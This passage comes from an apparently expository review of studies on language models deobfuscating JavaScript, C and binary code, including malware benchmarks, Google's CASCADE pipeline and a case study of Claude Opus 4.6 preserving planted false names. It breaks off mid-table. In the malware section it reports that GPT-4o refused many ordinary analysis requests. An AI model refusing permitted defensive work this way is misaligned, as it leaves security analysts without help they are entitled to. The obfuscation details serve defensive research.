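The original code takes digits from the left, while Codestral's version takes them from the right. For 729, both add 7, 2 and 9 and print "Yes". Codestral's version is shorter and clearer, and Chen and colleagues call it semantically correct.

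The two programs behave differently if the input has 400 digits. JavaScript can't store a number that large in its usual format, so `rest` starts out as `Infinity`. The original then divides infinity by infinity, gets a value that isn't a number, and prints "No". Codestral's version never stops, because infinity divided by 10 is still infinity.

This difference wouldn't matter to most people who want to know what the program is for, but it could matter a lot if the reconstruction replaced the original on a public website. A visitor could then make the program hang with one long input.

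### Malware that becomes simpler and stops working

JsDeObsBench also includes 4,515 obfuscated malicious programs. These have no test cases, so Chen and colleagues ran them in a tool that records actions such as requesting a web address, writing a file or changing system settings. A reconstruction counted as correct if it produced the same record as the original.

On average, 14.89% of the models' reconstructions did so, compared with 84.14% and 86.20% for the two conventional tools. GPT-4o's rate was 7.73%, largely because it refused many requests.

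Mistral had the highest simplification score on malware, 0.64, but preserved the recorded behaviour in only 3.10% of programs. When the obfuscation was debug protection, its simplification score rose to 0.77, but none of its reconstructions behaved like the original. The score goes up whenever the code gets shorter, even if the missing part is the attack, so an empty file, which is valid JavaScript, would get the maximum score of 1.

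A similarity score can also be low when the reconstructed code behaves correctly. One malicious program downloads a file, saves it to a temporary folder and runs it. CodeLlama replaced names such as `YyNofa` and `EzrMLeuGD` with ordinary ones such as `shell` and `xhr`, and turned encoded characters back into readable text. The recorded behaviour was the same, but the similarity score was only 0.0946 out of 1. The malware's author had obfuscated the original to hide what it did, so a closer match would have been harder to read.

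### Explaining and rebuilding the same code

We might expect a model that can rebuild a program correctly to explain it correctly too. Nikiema, Samhi and colleagues (2025), in *The Code Barrier*, tested both abilities in 13 models, using solutions to 250 Java problems. They obfuscated each solution by renaming its variables, adding dead code or encrypting its numbers and text.

Other language models compared each explanation with a reference description of the problem. The researchers compiled and ran the reconstructed code, then compared its output with the expected result. When dead code had been added to the original programs, 60% to 70% of the reconstructions from several models compiled, but only 40% to 50% passed the tests.

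General-purpose models usually gave better descriptions, while models specialised for code usually produced better reconstructions. GPT-4o was an exception and did very well on both. Success at one task is therefore a weak guide to success at the other, at least when comparing types of model. Nikiema and colleagues don't report whether a model that explained a particular program correctly was also more likely to rebuild it correctly, which would be more direct evidence.

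The kinds of obfuscation also affected the tasks differently:

| Obfuscation | Average fall in accurate descriptions | Difficulty of rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed variables | 18.6 points | Easiest |
| Dead code | 6.2 points | Intermediate |
| Encrypted numbers and text | 21.4 points | Hardest |

Renaming harmed descriptions three times as much as dead code did, but it was the easiest change to handle when rebuilding the code. This makes sense because a model can pass the tests by copying each statement and giving the variables any consistent names, without knowing what the program is for. To remove dead code, the model has to decide which statements affect the result, and a mistake can break the program.

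The paper gives conflicting accounts of which models wrote the descriptions. In its account of the method, each model rebuilds the obfuscated code and GPT-4o then describes the rebuilt version, but according to a later passage, all 13 models wrote the descriptions themselves. If the first account is right, the description scores for obfuscated code partly measure how well each model rebuilt the code and partly how well GPT-4o could explain it. The two tasks would then be less independent than they appear, and any agreement between them would be hard to interpret.

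Nikiema and colleagues also examined reconstructions that passed the tests. They had GPT-4o describe the rebuilt and original programs, then compared the descriptions. By this measure, average success was 22.7% for renamed variables, 16.3% for dead code and 12.7% for encrypted values. They also analyzed programs manually and found that some of the working ones were still partly obfuscated.

### Counting paths through a program

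A set of test inputs covers only the cases that someone thought to include. Symbolic execution chooses inputs more systematically. It treats the input as an unknown x rather than a specific number such as 5, and records the conditions that lead to each path through the code. It can then find an actual input for each path. The number of paths can grow exponentially, so large or heavily obfuscated programs may be impractical to analyse.

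Feng and Saha (2025), in *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?*, ran KLEE, a tool of this kind, on 170 C programs. They made four obfuscated versions of each program, with flattened control flow, misleading conditions that always have the same result, roundabout arithmetic or disguised branches. They then fine-tuned three models to recover the original programs. One training setup used only pairs of obfuscated and original code, and the other added KLEE's path conditions, statistics and test inputs.

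Their measure of behaviour compares the number of test cases that KLEE generates for the original and for the reconstruction. It doesn't compare what the two programs return. One of their sample functions shows the weakness:

```c
int f(int x) {
    if (x > 0) return x + 1;
    else return x - 1;
}
```

KLEE should find two paths in a function that returns `x + 1` for positive inputs and `x - 1` for the rest. If a model swapped the two expressions, the function would return 4 instead of 6 for an input of 5. It would still have two paths, so the incorrect version would get a perfect score. A correct reconstruction with fewer branches could lose points.

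The scores show that readable code can be badly wrong. This table gives the results for roundabout arithmetic when the models had KLEE's information. The path and readability scores run from 0 to 100, and the readability score combines names, structure and comments.

| Fine-tuned model | Code that compiles | Path-count score | Readability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.9% | 94.70 | 57.45 |
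| Codestral | 76.5% | 54.47 | 51.91 |
| Ministral 8B | 27.3% | 30.34 | 60.94 |

Ministral produced the most readable code by this measure, but nearly three-quarters of it didn't compile.

KLEE's information raised the path-count score for every model and every type of obfuscation. Feng and Saha take this as evidence that it helps models preserve behaviour. But the information came from the original program and included its test cases and path statistics. Because the score compares numbers of test cases, some of the improvement may come from models matching the original program's number. An analyst with only the obfuscated program would have to get this information from it, which is much harder.

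The effect on compilation was less consistent than the abstract suggests. More of GPT-4.1-mini's code compiled for all four types of obfuscation, but Ministral's successful compilations in misleading conditions fell from 17 to 11 out of 33.

### Binary code that nobody can run after rebuilding

Security analysts often have only a compiled program, or binary, which contains machine instructions instead of source code. A decompiler translates these instructions into pseudocode that resembles C. The pseudocode is much easier to read than the machine instructions, but it usually can't run, so the model's output can't run either.

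*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this task, built from 2,092 C and C++ programs. The benchmark covers 63 combinations of six obfuscation types, across four processor architectures and four levels of compiler optimisation. The paper tests models on samples of 500 functions per configuration. It criticises earlier work for relying on too few measures. That work includes a framework by Tkachenko and colleagues that assesses deobfuscation on several dimensions.

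The benchmark measures text overlap, simplicity and reading effort. In place of execution it uses a "semantic preservation" score with two parts. For the first part, a small language model converts the original and rebuilt functions into lists of numbers, and the score measures how closely these lists align. The second part is the share of parameters, global variables, function calls and return values that the functions have in common. If E is the first part and J the second, the score is:

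S = 0.55E + 0.45J

The researchers chose the weights by testing how well the score distinguished matching from non-matching pairs of functions. On new data, a matching pair scored higher than a non-matching pair about 92.5% of the time. This makes the score useful for recognising related functions, but a score near 70% doesn't necessarily mean that 70% of the behaviour survived.

The results for untouched code show this. The table covers bogus control flow, which adds branches that don't affect the program's result. Effort is Halstead effort, an estimate of the work needed to understand the code, and is given in tens of thousands.

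| Code | Semantic preservation | Reading effort |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated code, unchanged | 71.04% | 19.59 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 73.34% | 11.60 |
| ReCopilot | 71.17% | 19.57 |
| OpenAI o1 | 70.27% | 10.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.38% | 7.20 |
| GPT-4o | 68.08% | 11.97 |

The obfuscation preserves behaviour by design, so a true measure of equivalence would give the unchanged code 100%, but it scores 71.04%. ReCopilot, a model trained for other kinds of binary analysis, hardly changed the effort needed to read the code and got almost the same semantic score as the unchanged code.

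DeepSeek-R1 reduced the effort by more than 60%, but its output scored slightly lower than the untouched code. It may have damaged some functions, or rewritten them in a way that preserved their behaviour but lowered the score. We can't tell which without running the code or proving equivalence.

The paper also reports that DeepSeek-R1 preserved 62.89% of "semantic fidelity" when the researchers combined all six types of obfuscation, compared with 54.62% for ReCopilot. These scores support ranking the models on this measure, but they aren't comparable with JsDeObsBench's pass rates, because a program could share most of the original's function calls and still fail every test.

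### Letting the model find the code but not rewrite it

Another approach is to limit the model to a task whose answer is easy to check. *CASCADE* (Jiang, Kovuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google uses to analyse malicious JavaScript. The system mainly targets the string obfuscation produced by Obfuscator.IO, which JsDeObsBench also uses.

Here is a simplified line of obfuscated code from the paper:

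```javascript
console[getString(438)](getString(442));
```

The original line is `console.log('Hello World!')`. The hidden words start at entries 8 and 12 of the string table. One function moves the first entry to the back of the table seven times, which puts the words at entries 1 and 5. `getString` then subtracts 437 from each number to get 1 and 5, and looks up those entries. If the table were shifted one place too many or too few, `getString` would retrieve the wrong words.

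CASCADE restores the strings in five steps:

1. A filter selects files that show signs of Obfuscator.IO.
2. The system numbers the top-level statements in the file. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash identifies which ones contain the string table, the lookup function and the code that rotates the table. Its answer consists of three statement numbers.
3. The system checks that the three pieces depend on one another in the expected way and on nothing else in the file. If they don't, it discards Gemini's answer.
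4. It removes these pieces from the program and runs them in an isolated JavaScript engine, which puts the table in the right order.
5. A compiler analysis follows known values through the remaining code. When it reaches a call such as `getString(438)`, it gets the result from the engine and puts the string in place of the call.

The last step can also follow indirect calls. If `x(a, b)` returns `getString(a - 1)`, the analysis resolves `x(439, 101)` by substituting 439 for `a` and calling `getString(438)`. Gemini doesn't do this arithmetic or write any of the resulting program.

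Jiang and colleagues limited Gemini's role for several reasons. Restoring one file can require hundreds of exact calculations, and a single mistake can reverse a condition. A person can easily check three statement numbers, whereas checking a whole rewritten program means showing that it behaves the same as the original. Short answers also cost less, which matters for a system that processes millions of files a day.

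Jiang and colleagues also saw a model replace a program's unusual behaviour with a familiar pattern. When they asked the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro to deobfuscate a program that prints "world hello", it answered "hello world", even though it had identified the correct order in its written reasoning. They suggest that "hello world" biased the answer because it is the more common phrase in the model's training data.

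Fixed rules could find the decoding functions instead, but small changes to the code break them. Webcrack, the conventional tool, fails if someone changes `while (!![])` to `while (!false)`, even though both loop forever. Gemini is better suited to recognising such variations.

To test the system, the researchers applied four levels of obfuscation to about 3,000 JavaScript files:

| Measure | Result |
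|---|---|
| Files for which Gemini returned an answer | 11,655 of 11,740 (99.28%) |
| Correct answers among those returned | 11,604 of 11,655 (99.56%) |
| Files that the string-recovery step completed | 11,610 of 11,736 (98.93%) |
| Average number of values recovered per file | 945 |
| Average running time | 2.3 seconds |

Gemini was correct for 98.84% of the files if missing answers count as failures. At the highest level of obfuscation, this fell to 96.25%, mainly because some files were too long for the model.

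The 98.93% figure is the share of files whose program ran without crashing and finished within 60 seconds, not the share reconstructed correctly. It can't be an end-to-end rate either, because slightly more files succeeded in this step than had correct answers from Gemini. Jiang and colleagues don't report comparing the outputs of the original and restored programs.

The main reason to trust CASCADE is therefore its design. If the compiler rules are correct and Gemini has found the right functions, replacing a call with the string it returns preserves the program's behaviour. That is a stronger basis for trust than a model's fluent rewrite, but running the restored files on tests would help find mistakes in the rules or their implementation.

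The same design preserves bad names. If the original program used the misleading property name `average`, CASCADE would retrieve it from the string table and write it back, because no step compares a name with what the function does.

Guzmán Lorenzo observed that a wrong name can remain in rebuilt code. This alone doesn't show that a model misunderstood the program, because a tool that correctly restores every string would keep the wrong name too.

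## Repeated runs on one deobfuscation task

Language models rarely give the same answer twice, so a wrong name that survives in one reconstruction could be due to chance. In an April 2026 case study, Guzmán Lorenzo therefore sent a model the same obfuscated program several times, then changed the names or the wording of the request and repeated the test. Nearly all the runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Given the standard request to deobfuscate the code, the model kept wrong names every time, usually beside a comment that described the code correctly. When asked to write a new version, it mostly used the right names.

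### How a wrong name reaches the model

The main test program arranges a network on the screen. It treats the points as objects that repel each other and the links between them as springs, and a damping factor slows the points until the layout settles. Before obfuscating the program, Guzmán Lorenzo gave some of its properties false names. The repulsion strength became `attraction`, and the damping factor became `amplification`.

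This invented sketch shows the idea in one dimension, using two of the program's values:

```javascript
const config = { attraction: 4000, amplification: 0.92 };

const dx = node.x - other.x;
const force = config.attraction / (dx * dx);
node.vx += dx > 0 ? force : -force;
node.vx *= config.amplification;
```

Both names suggest the opposite of what the code does. Suppose `node` is at position 300 and `other` is at 200. Then `dx` is 100 and the force is 4,000 / 10,000, or 0.4. The program adds 0.4 to the node's velocity, which pushes it to the right, away from the other point. The last line multiplies the velocity by 0.92, which slows the node down.

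The obfuscator discards local names such as `dx` and `force`, but by default it doesn't rename properties. The tool's documentation, npm's *JavaScript obfuscator*, warns that renaming them "MAY break your code". The obfuscator can still hide them, though. As Jiang and colleagues explain, it rewrites `chrome.cookies` as `chrome["cookies"]`, which turns the property name into an ordinary string, and then hides the string. In simplified form, the line that calculates the force might become:

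```javascript
const _0x3f = _0x1b[_0x4c(0x1b6)] / (_0x2e * _0x2e);
```

The call `_0x4c(0x1b6)` fetches an entry from the string table, which may store "attraction" in encoded form, such as `YXR0cmFjdGlvbg==` in standard base64. A model that decodes this entry correctly recovers the false name, the only original word left in the line. To learn that the force pushes the points apart, the model has to follow the signs through several lines of meaningless names.

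CASCADE would restore the same false name. A language model can also detect that the name doesn't fit the code, and the experiments test what the model does in that case.

### The two programs and the runs

The study has 192 automated runs in 50 conditions, most with 3 to 6 runs each. Of these, 183 used Opus 4.6 and 9 used Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. Each run was a separate request, and the model had no memory of earlier runs and no tools. Guzmán Lorenzo left the temperature at its default, so answers could vary between runs. An earlier set of 28 exploratory runs took place in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where the model could use tools.

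The second program, about 110 lines long, finds a route across a grid with the A* algorithm. A* keeps an "open set" of cells to consider and a "closed set" of cells it has finished with. It gives each open cell a g score, the cost of reaching it so far, and adds a heuristic, an estimate of the distance still to go. The total is the f score, and the algorithm always continues from the open cell with the lowest one. Guzmán Lorenzo changed these names:

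| False name | Correct name |
|---|---|
| `penalty` | `heuristic` |
| `adjacentCost` | `diagonalCost` |
| `openSet` and `closedSet` | The same two names, exchanged |
| `fScore` and `gScore` | The same two names, exchanged |
| `ancestors` | `neighbors` |

Some of these names are much worse than others. The name `penalty` is vague but not absurd, because the heuristic does add to a cell's score. Swapping `openSet` and `closedSet` makes it look as if the algorithm has finished with the cells it is about to consider.

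A script scored the answers by extracting the blocks of code and searching them for the false and correct names.

### Wrong names with correct comments

When asked to deobfuscate the code, Opus 4.6 kept false names in all eight baseline runs on the network program and all five on the pathfinding program. In 15 of 17 runs on the network program that contained a false name, it also described the operation correctly in a comment. The result looks something like this invented line:

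```javascript
const force = config.attraction / (dx * dx); // pushes nodes apart
```

In the mutation studies, GPT-4's descriptions were often false. Here the comment correctly describes what the line does, but the name beside it is false, so someone who skims the names would think the line does the opposite.

The comments make it unlikely that the model believed the force was attractive. They are weaker evidence that it worked out the direction of the force from the code. Programs that lay out networks this way normally make the points repel each other, so a model that recognises the type of program could write "pushes nodes apart" without checking the signs in the code. One test would be to change the program so that the points attract each other and see whether the comments change, but the study doesn't include it.

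Heavier obfuscation had an odd effect. Guzmán Lorenzo tried three levels and counted how often the two main false names appeared in the rebuilt code:

| Obfuscation | `attraction` | `amplification` |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Medium | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Heavy | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The heavy setting cuts strings into pieces, and Guzmán Lorenzo thinks this is why `amplification` disappeared. `attraction` probably stayed because it is shorter. According to npm, the obfuscator cuts strings into pieces of 10 characters by default. "Attraction" has exactly 10 letters and would stay whole, while "amplification" has 13 and would become "amplificat" and "ion". If the study used the default, the model kept the name it could decode in one piece but not the one it had to put back together. That would suggest that a false name persists partly because it is readily available, and that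 the model does little extra work to preserve it.

### Asking the model to check

Guzmán Lorenzo tried four prompts, including explicit requests to check the names, with three runs of each. The false names survived in all 12 runs. The model took longer, averaging 52.6 seconds compared with 36.6 in the baseline, but it may have spent the extra time writing a longer answer rather than checking names.

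Changing the task made much more difference. In another set of runs on the network program, the model received one of three requests, five times each. This table shows how many of the five answers had each word somewhere in the code:

| Request | `attraction` (false) | `repulsion` (correct) | `amplification` (false) | `damping` (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deobfuscate the code | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
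| Rewrite it with correct names | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Write a fresh version from scratch | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

When asked for a fresh version, Opus 4.6 used `repulsion` every time and `attraction` only once. On the pathfinding program, all five fresh versions had the correct names and none had the false ones. So the model could find the right names for this code, and the baseline result can't be due to a lack of vocabulary or of the understanding needed to choose those names.

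Guzmán Lorenzo suggests that the model treats deobfuscation like translation. It keeps the decoded words and explains them in comments, much as a translator may keep a mistake in the original and add a note. When asked for a fresh version, the model no longer has a source text to preserve.

The explanation fits, but the requests differ in other ways too, as Guzmán Lorenzo acknowledges. Writing from scratch allows more freedom and doesn't require justifying a changed name. The fresh-version prompt also mentioned the subject, physics for one program and pathfinding for the other. That alone might prompt the field's usual vocabulary, such as "repel" for points and "heuristic" for A*. A request to "deobfuscate this physics simulation" would help separate the effect of naming the subject from the effect of asking for new code.

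The prompts in Face/Off, which warned models about changed names or asked for placeholders first, worked less well than the fresh-version request here. But they were meant to change how a model read the code before summarizing it, while the fresh-version request changes what the model is asked to produce.

### What the word search may be counting

In the table of requests, all five answers to the ordinary request to deobfuscate contain both `damping` and `amplification`, the false name for the same thing. The count for `damping` looks wrong, because it is unclear where the correct name would come from if the model kept the false one.

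Comments are the most likely source. They sit inside the blocks of code that the script searches, so unless the script removes them first, it would count the word in this invented line:

```javascript
amplification: 0.92, // velocity damping
```

`repulsion` appears only once under the same request, but this seems to be weak evidence against this explanation, because a search for that word would miss comments that say "repulsive force" or "pushes nodes apart". Damping has fewer common synonyms, so a search for it is less likely to miss relevant comments.

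This matters most for the middle row of the table. Suppose a model follows the instruction to use correct names and writes:

```javascript
repulsion: 4000, // originally "attraction"
```

This is a good answer because it corrects the name and tells the reader what the original was, but a search that included comments would count it as keeping `attraction`. Some of the 4 out of 5 in that row could be answers like this, and so could the single `attraction` in the row below. The counts for the 12 runs with verification prompts may have the same problem, since a model that has just checked a name may well mention it.

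The baseline result is more reliable. Guzmán Lorenzo read the answers behind the figure of 15 out of 17 and judged that the false names were in the code and the correct descriptions were in the comments. The raw answers and scoring scripts are public, so anyone could remove the comments and repeat the count.

A search for single words can also miscount when the false name is an ordinary term in the program's field. In one condition, the false name for repulsion was `velocity`, which appeared in 6 of 8 answers. But a simulation of moving points needs velocities, so the word belongs in the code even if the model renamed the force correctly. Depending on how the script searched, some of those six answers may have used the word correctly.

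### Names from another field

A false name may survive only if it sounds plausible. Attraction is at least a force, so a model could accept `attraction` more easily than a word from an unrelated field. To test this, Guzmán Lorenzo replaced `attraction` with `combustion` and `amplification` with `communication`, words of the same length that have nothing to do with repulsion or damping.

The unrelated words survived just as often. In this table, "kept" means that both the false and the correct names appeared in the code, and "corrected" means that only the correct ones did:

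| Names in the string table | Result |
|---|---|
| False physics terms | Kept, 5 of 5 |
| Two unrelated words among physics terms | Kept, 5 of 5 |
| Unrelated words for every setting | Kept, 5 of 5 |
| Engineering terms for every setting | Corrected, 5 of 5 |

In the pathfinding program, `invoice` replaced the heuristic's name, and `purchaseCost` replaced the name for the cost of a diagonal move. The model also kept false names in all five runs on this program.

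The model kept words that no programmer would choose, as we would expect if it were copying whatever it decoded. The near fit of `attraction` therefore doesn't explain why the model accepted it.

The engineering terms are the exception. When every setting had an engineering name, such as `inductance` for repulsion, the model replaced them all. Guzmán Lorenzo proposes that the model responds to the names as a set, replacing them with the right vocabulary if they all come from one recognizable field and the code clearly belongs to another, but keeping them if they are a jumble of unrelated words. In one exploratory run, the model also discarded a full set of malware-related names and worked out new ones.

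Earlier tests with other sets of names support this less clearly:

| False name | Correct name | Field of the whole set | Answers with the false name |
|---|---|---|---|
| `velocity` | `repulsion` | Game development | 6 of 8 |
| `acceleration` | `damping` | Game development | 0 of 8 |
| `yield` | `repulsion` | Finance | 3 of 5 |
| `inductance` | `repulsion` | Engineering | 0 of 5 |

`velocity` usually stayed and `acceleration` never did, although both came from the game-development names. If the model's output depended only on the set as a whole, the two should have stayed about equally often. The word search might explain the difference, for the reason given above, or the output might depend on individual names too. The finance names also produced mixed results, although they form as coherent a set as the engineering ones. Guzmán Lorenzo treats these tests as exploratory, and only the engineering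 set gave a clean correction.

### Readable code and a second model

In two exploratory runs on code that wasn't obfuscated, one program had four false names and the other had five, and Opus 4.6 kept none of them. In an exploratory run on obfuscated code, it kept all of about ten false names. We would expect this difference if the model corrects a name more readily when the surrounding code is easy to follow. The difference would also fit what Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, the paper on Face/Off, which is that names have less effect when the answer is recoverable from nearby code. But these are single runs with different sets of false names, so they justify little more than doing the experiment properly.

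The model also dismissed false comments in readable code, the kind of text that misled older models in CodeCrash. It carried over only one alteration, a constant called `TAU` set to 6.283. Tau is the number of radians in a full circle, about 6.283185, so the value is slightly too small. Guzmán Lorenzo lists this as a successful manipulation, but keeping the value is hardly a mistake in a reconstruction, because correcting it would change what the program calculates.

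Another way to catch false names is to have a second model look for them. In a small pilot, Guzmán Lorenzo gave the deobfuscated code, with its false names and correct comments, to a new session and asked the model to verify each name. Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 each did this three times and flagged false names in two runs, but none of the six answers fully corrected the code.

The flags may be weaker evidence than they seem. The code came with correct comments, so a model could find the problem by comparing `attraction` with the comment next to it, without understanding the code. The pilot also had no correctly named program for comparison, so we don't know how often the models would have flagged good names. False alarms are a problem in similar work. *DocPrism* (2025), which presents a tool for finding places where code and its documentation disagree, reports that models with standard prompts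 flagged 90% to 97% of functions. The tool has the model sort the mismatches into categories and then filters them, which reduced the rate to between 14% and 19%.

Guzmán Lorenzo suggests giving the second model only pseudocode, or making it invent names from scratch. Either would remove the false names it might otherwise keep.

### Failure or preservation

The main result fits both earlier interpretations, that the model fails to apply information it has or that it is right to keep names that belong to the program.

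One argument for preservation is that "deobfuscate" normally means to recover the original, and researchers often score it that way. *More Context, Mixed Results* counts how many original identifiers a model recovers exactly, and gives an example where the model recovered three out of five. By that measure, restoring `attraction` would be a success. Keeping `combustion` fits this view too, since someone restoring a text keeps the strange words along with the plausible ones.

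But a model that kept names on principle should also have kept `inductance` and the other engineering names. They were just as much a part of their program, and other code could have depended on them just as easily, yet the model replaced them without being told to.

It also matters where the false word appears. A model that writes `config.attraction` may be preserving the original property name, but if it then names a new local variable `attractionForce`, it has added a false name, which keeping the original names doesn't explain. Searching the code for words doesn't separate the two cases, though they could be counted using the public answers.

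A more direct test would be to tell the model in one prompt that no other file uses these properties, and in another that several files do. If the model keeps names to avoid breaking other files, it should change them in the first case and keep them in the second. If it keeps them in both, it is probably just copying.

The best answer may be one that the study scores as a failure:

```javascript
const repulsion = config.attraction; // original property name kept
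```

This line keeps the name that other code may need and gives the reader an accurate one to use afterward. Because both names appear in the code, an answer with this line falls into the same category as one that repeats the false name throughout. When Guzmán Lorenzo asked for correct names, the model often produced both. The study describes this as increasing the conflict rather than resolving it, though some of those answers may have resolved it well.

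### What a fresh version can break

Guzmán Lorenzo suggests asking the model to reimplement the program from scratch after deobfuscating it. This makes sense for understanding the code, but it is riskier for anyone who plans to run the result in place of the original.

Suppose a separate settings file contains `{ "attraction": 2500 }`, but the fresh version reads `repulsion` instead. JavaScript returns `undefined` for a missing property rather than stopping with an error, and dividing `undefined` by a number gives `NaN` ("not a number"). The `NaN` then spreads to the velocity and the position, and the point disappears from the screen. If the fresh version falls back on a default of 4,000, the mismatch is harder to notice, because the layout still works but the user's setting no longer has any effect.

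npm describes an option that avoids this problem, a saved list of names that keeps properties the same across several files. A model that sees only one file can't know what the other files need.

To check that the fresh versions still did the same thing, Guzmán Lorenzo looked for selected formulas and values in them. For the network program, these were the formulas for repulsion, springs, damping and the pull towards the centre, and the numbers 4,000, 0.004, 0.92 and 0.0003. For pathfinding, they included the form of the heuristic, the score calculation, the cost of a diagonal move and the maximum number of steps. All ten versions passed.

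This makes it unlikely that the model got the names right by writing a different textbook program, but it doesn't show that the programs are equivalent. Two versions of the network program could contain the same damping formula but apply it at different points. If a node has a velocity of 10, one version might move it by 10 and then slow it to 9.2, while the other slows it first and moves it by 9.2. Both would pass the check, but their layouts would differ after one step.

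The pathfinding program is also sensitive to small changes. Its heuristic is the Manhattan distance, which counts horizontal and vertical steps. This puts a diagonal neighbour at a distance of 2, but the program allows a direct diagonal move of length 1.414. Because the heuristic can overestimate the remaining distance, A* may not find the shortest route, and the route it finds can depend on how the program chooses between cells with equal scores. A fresh version that breaks ties differently could return a longer or shorter route and still contain every item on the list. Running both versions on the same few hundred grids would be a much better test.

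### How far the results extend

The study is small, and one person designed the programs, chose the false names and judged the comments while knowing what result to expect. Nobody else has rescored the 15 out of 17. Haiku 4.5 partly checked the automatic counts by looking for `attraction` and `amplification` in 20 of the answers, and it agreed with the script on 17. In the other three, Haiku found `attraction` where the script had missed it, so the script may slightly undercount. But this check, too, was for whether the words appeared in the blocks of code, so it doesn't show whether Haiku or the script counted comments.

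Five runs are too few to determine a rate precisely. If the model kept a false name 55% of the time, it would still keep it in all five runs about one time in 20. The 12 runs with verification prompts are more informative, though they combine four different prompts. If the true rate were 78%, a result of 12 out of 12 would also occur about one time in 20.

Asking for a fresh version had an effect large enough to show up in samples of this size. If the wording made no difference, a split as uneven as 5 out of 5 against 1 out of 5 would happen by chance about 5% of the time. That split alone is weak evidence, especially in a study with 50 conditions, but the pathfinding program gave a clearer split of 5 against 0.

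More runs on the same programs wouldn't tell us how general the effect is, because repeating a test 100 times can show precisely how one model treats one program but not how it would treat another. Both programs here are also standard algorithms with well-known vocabularies, which makes it easy to find the right names when writing from scratch. A company's billing rules have no textbook version, so a model asked to reimplement them might have no better names to use than those in the string table, and the fresh-version request could help much less.

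No independent replication seems to have appeared. *More Context, Mixed Results* covers names that an obfuscator has made meaningless, so it doesn't test whether a model keeps false ones. Guzmán Lorenzo lists GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and open-source models as the next to test. He also proposes giving a model two string tables for the same program, one with false names and one with correct ones. The model would then have to choose between them, so it couldn't keep a false name just because no other was available.

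## Studies of people reading code

A wrong name or a false explanation does harm when somebody believes it. In Guzmán Lorenzo's tests, the model usually wrote a correct comment beside the wrong name. His counts don't measure which of the two a programmer would rely on, which would take an experiment with people. Researchers have run such experiments on names since the 1980s, and more recently they have observed people working with names and explanations that a model supplied.

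### Good names, no names and bad names

Descriptive names help when a task requires understanding the code. *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* reports that 88 Java developers found a semantic defect, meaning a mistake in what the code does, about 14% faster with descriptive names than with shorter, vaguer ones. The advantage disappeared when they looked for a syntax error, which a reader can find without knowing what the code is for. Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt gave 72 professional C# developers a similar task with letters, abbreviations or whole words as names, and found that shorter names took longer to understand (*Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*).

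Neither experiment set out to test false names. Avidan and Feitelson (2017), in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, came across some by accident. They asked nine professional developers to explain six methods from popular Java libraries. In every version they replaced the method's own name with `xxx`. Some developers saw the original variable names from the start. Others began with single letters. Here is one of the methods in that form, shortened and rewritten in Python:

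```python
def xxx(a, b, c):
    d = max(b, 0)
    e = min(len(a), c) - 1
    while d < e:
        a[d], a[e] = a[e], a[d]
        d += 1
        e -= 1
```

The loop reverses part of an array by swapping the items at the two ends of a range and working inward. Developers who first saw letters in place of names had up to ten minutes to work this out. The researchers then revealed the names of either the parameters or the local variables, and finally the remaining names.

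Developers understood three of the six methods faster with the original names. For the other three, the names made no significant difference to speed. Several developers also misunderstood a method, and Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, reports that all these mistakes occurred with the original names. He concludes that the names were worse than meaningless letters, although the programmers who chose them presumably meant to help.

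The study had only nine developers, so there can't have been many mistakes to count. Nobody had decided in advance what false description the names suggested, either. The evidence is therefore weaker than in Face/Off, where the researchers could compare each answer with a known wrong description. But the names came from widely used code, so ordinary code probably misleads people too.

Parameter names also seem to matter more than local variable names for both people and models. In a thesis on the same experiment, Avidan reports that 80% of the developers found parameter names more useful. Face/Off found the same order for models, but the function's name, which the developers in the experiment never saw, mattered most.

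Even researchers can create a misleading name without noticing. Feitelson describes an experiment that abbreviated names to their first three consonants, so `start` became `str`. Most programmers read `str` as a string of text, but here the variable held an array of integers.

### Familiar features that mislead

Researchers call a feature of code a beacon if it suggests what the code is for beyond its immediate use. A name or the shape of a loop can be a beacon.

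Soloway and Ehrlich set two beacons against each other in an early experiment that Feitelson discusses. Participants had to fill in a missing `<` or `>`. This invented sketch has the same conflict:

```python
max = 1000000
for v in values:
    if v __ max:
        max = v
```

The name suggests `>`, but the starting value suggests `<`, because a search for the largest value normally starts with a low value. For the list [4, 9, 2], `<` gives 2, the smallest value, and `>` leaves the answer at 1,000,000.

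Soloway and Ehrlich meant to test the rule that a variable's name should reflect its function. Feitelson objects that they tested a more extreme case, in which a prominent name contradicts an easily missed number. Another difficulty is that the code has no definite behaviour with the symbol missing, so participants had to guess what the programmer intended, much as GPT-3.5-turbo did when it completed `even_odd_count`. Someone who chose `>` might have noticed the large number and thought it was the bug.

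Altered loops give clearer evidence because the code is complete. Feitelson cites work by Ajami and colleagues in which people made many more errors about a standard `for` loop when its start or end point was changed. He warns other experimenters that readers who recognise a textbook algorithm will expect it to work as usual. GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake when it described mutated merge sorts as if they were intact.

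### People and models on the same functions

Two studies from 2026 allow a direct comparison. In the first, *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) gave 50 computer science undergraduates 12 output-prediction questions each. The students had 75 minutes and could use pencil and paper but could not run code. The questions used 20 short functions, half in Python and half in JavaScript. Each function had five versions, and no student saw more than one version of the same function.

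One version of the code kept the original variable names, another replaced them with placeholders, and another used misleading names taken from other open-source code. All the misleading names in a function came from the same subject area. Another version altered the control flow, so that a plain comparison such as `x == y` might become a call to a function stored under a meaningless label, and the last combined this change with placeholders.

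Three of the same researchers then gave these functions to seven small open models for *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (June 2026). Four of the models were reasoning models, but only two of those scored well enough to compare with the students. This table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Version | All students | Least experienced | Most experienced | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SmolLM3-3B |
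|---|---|---|---|---|---|
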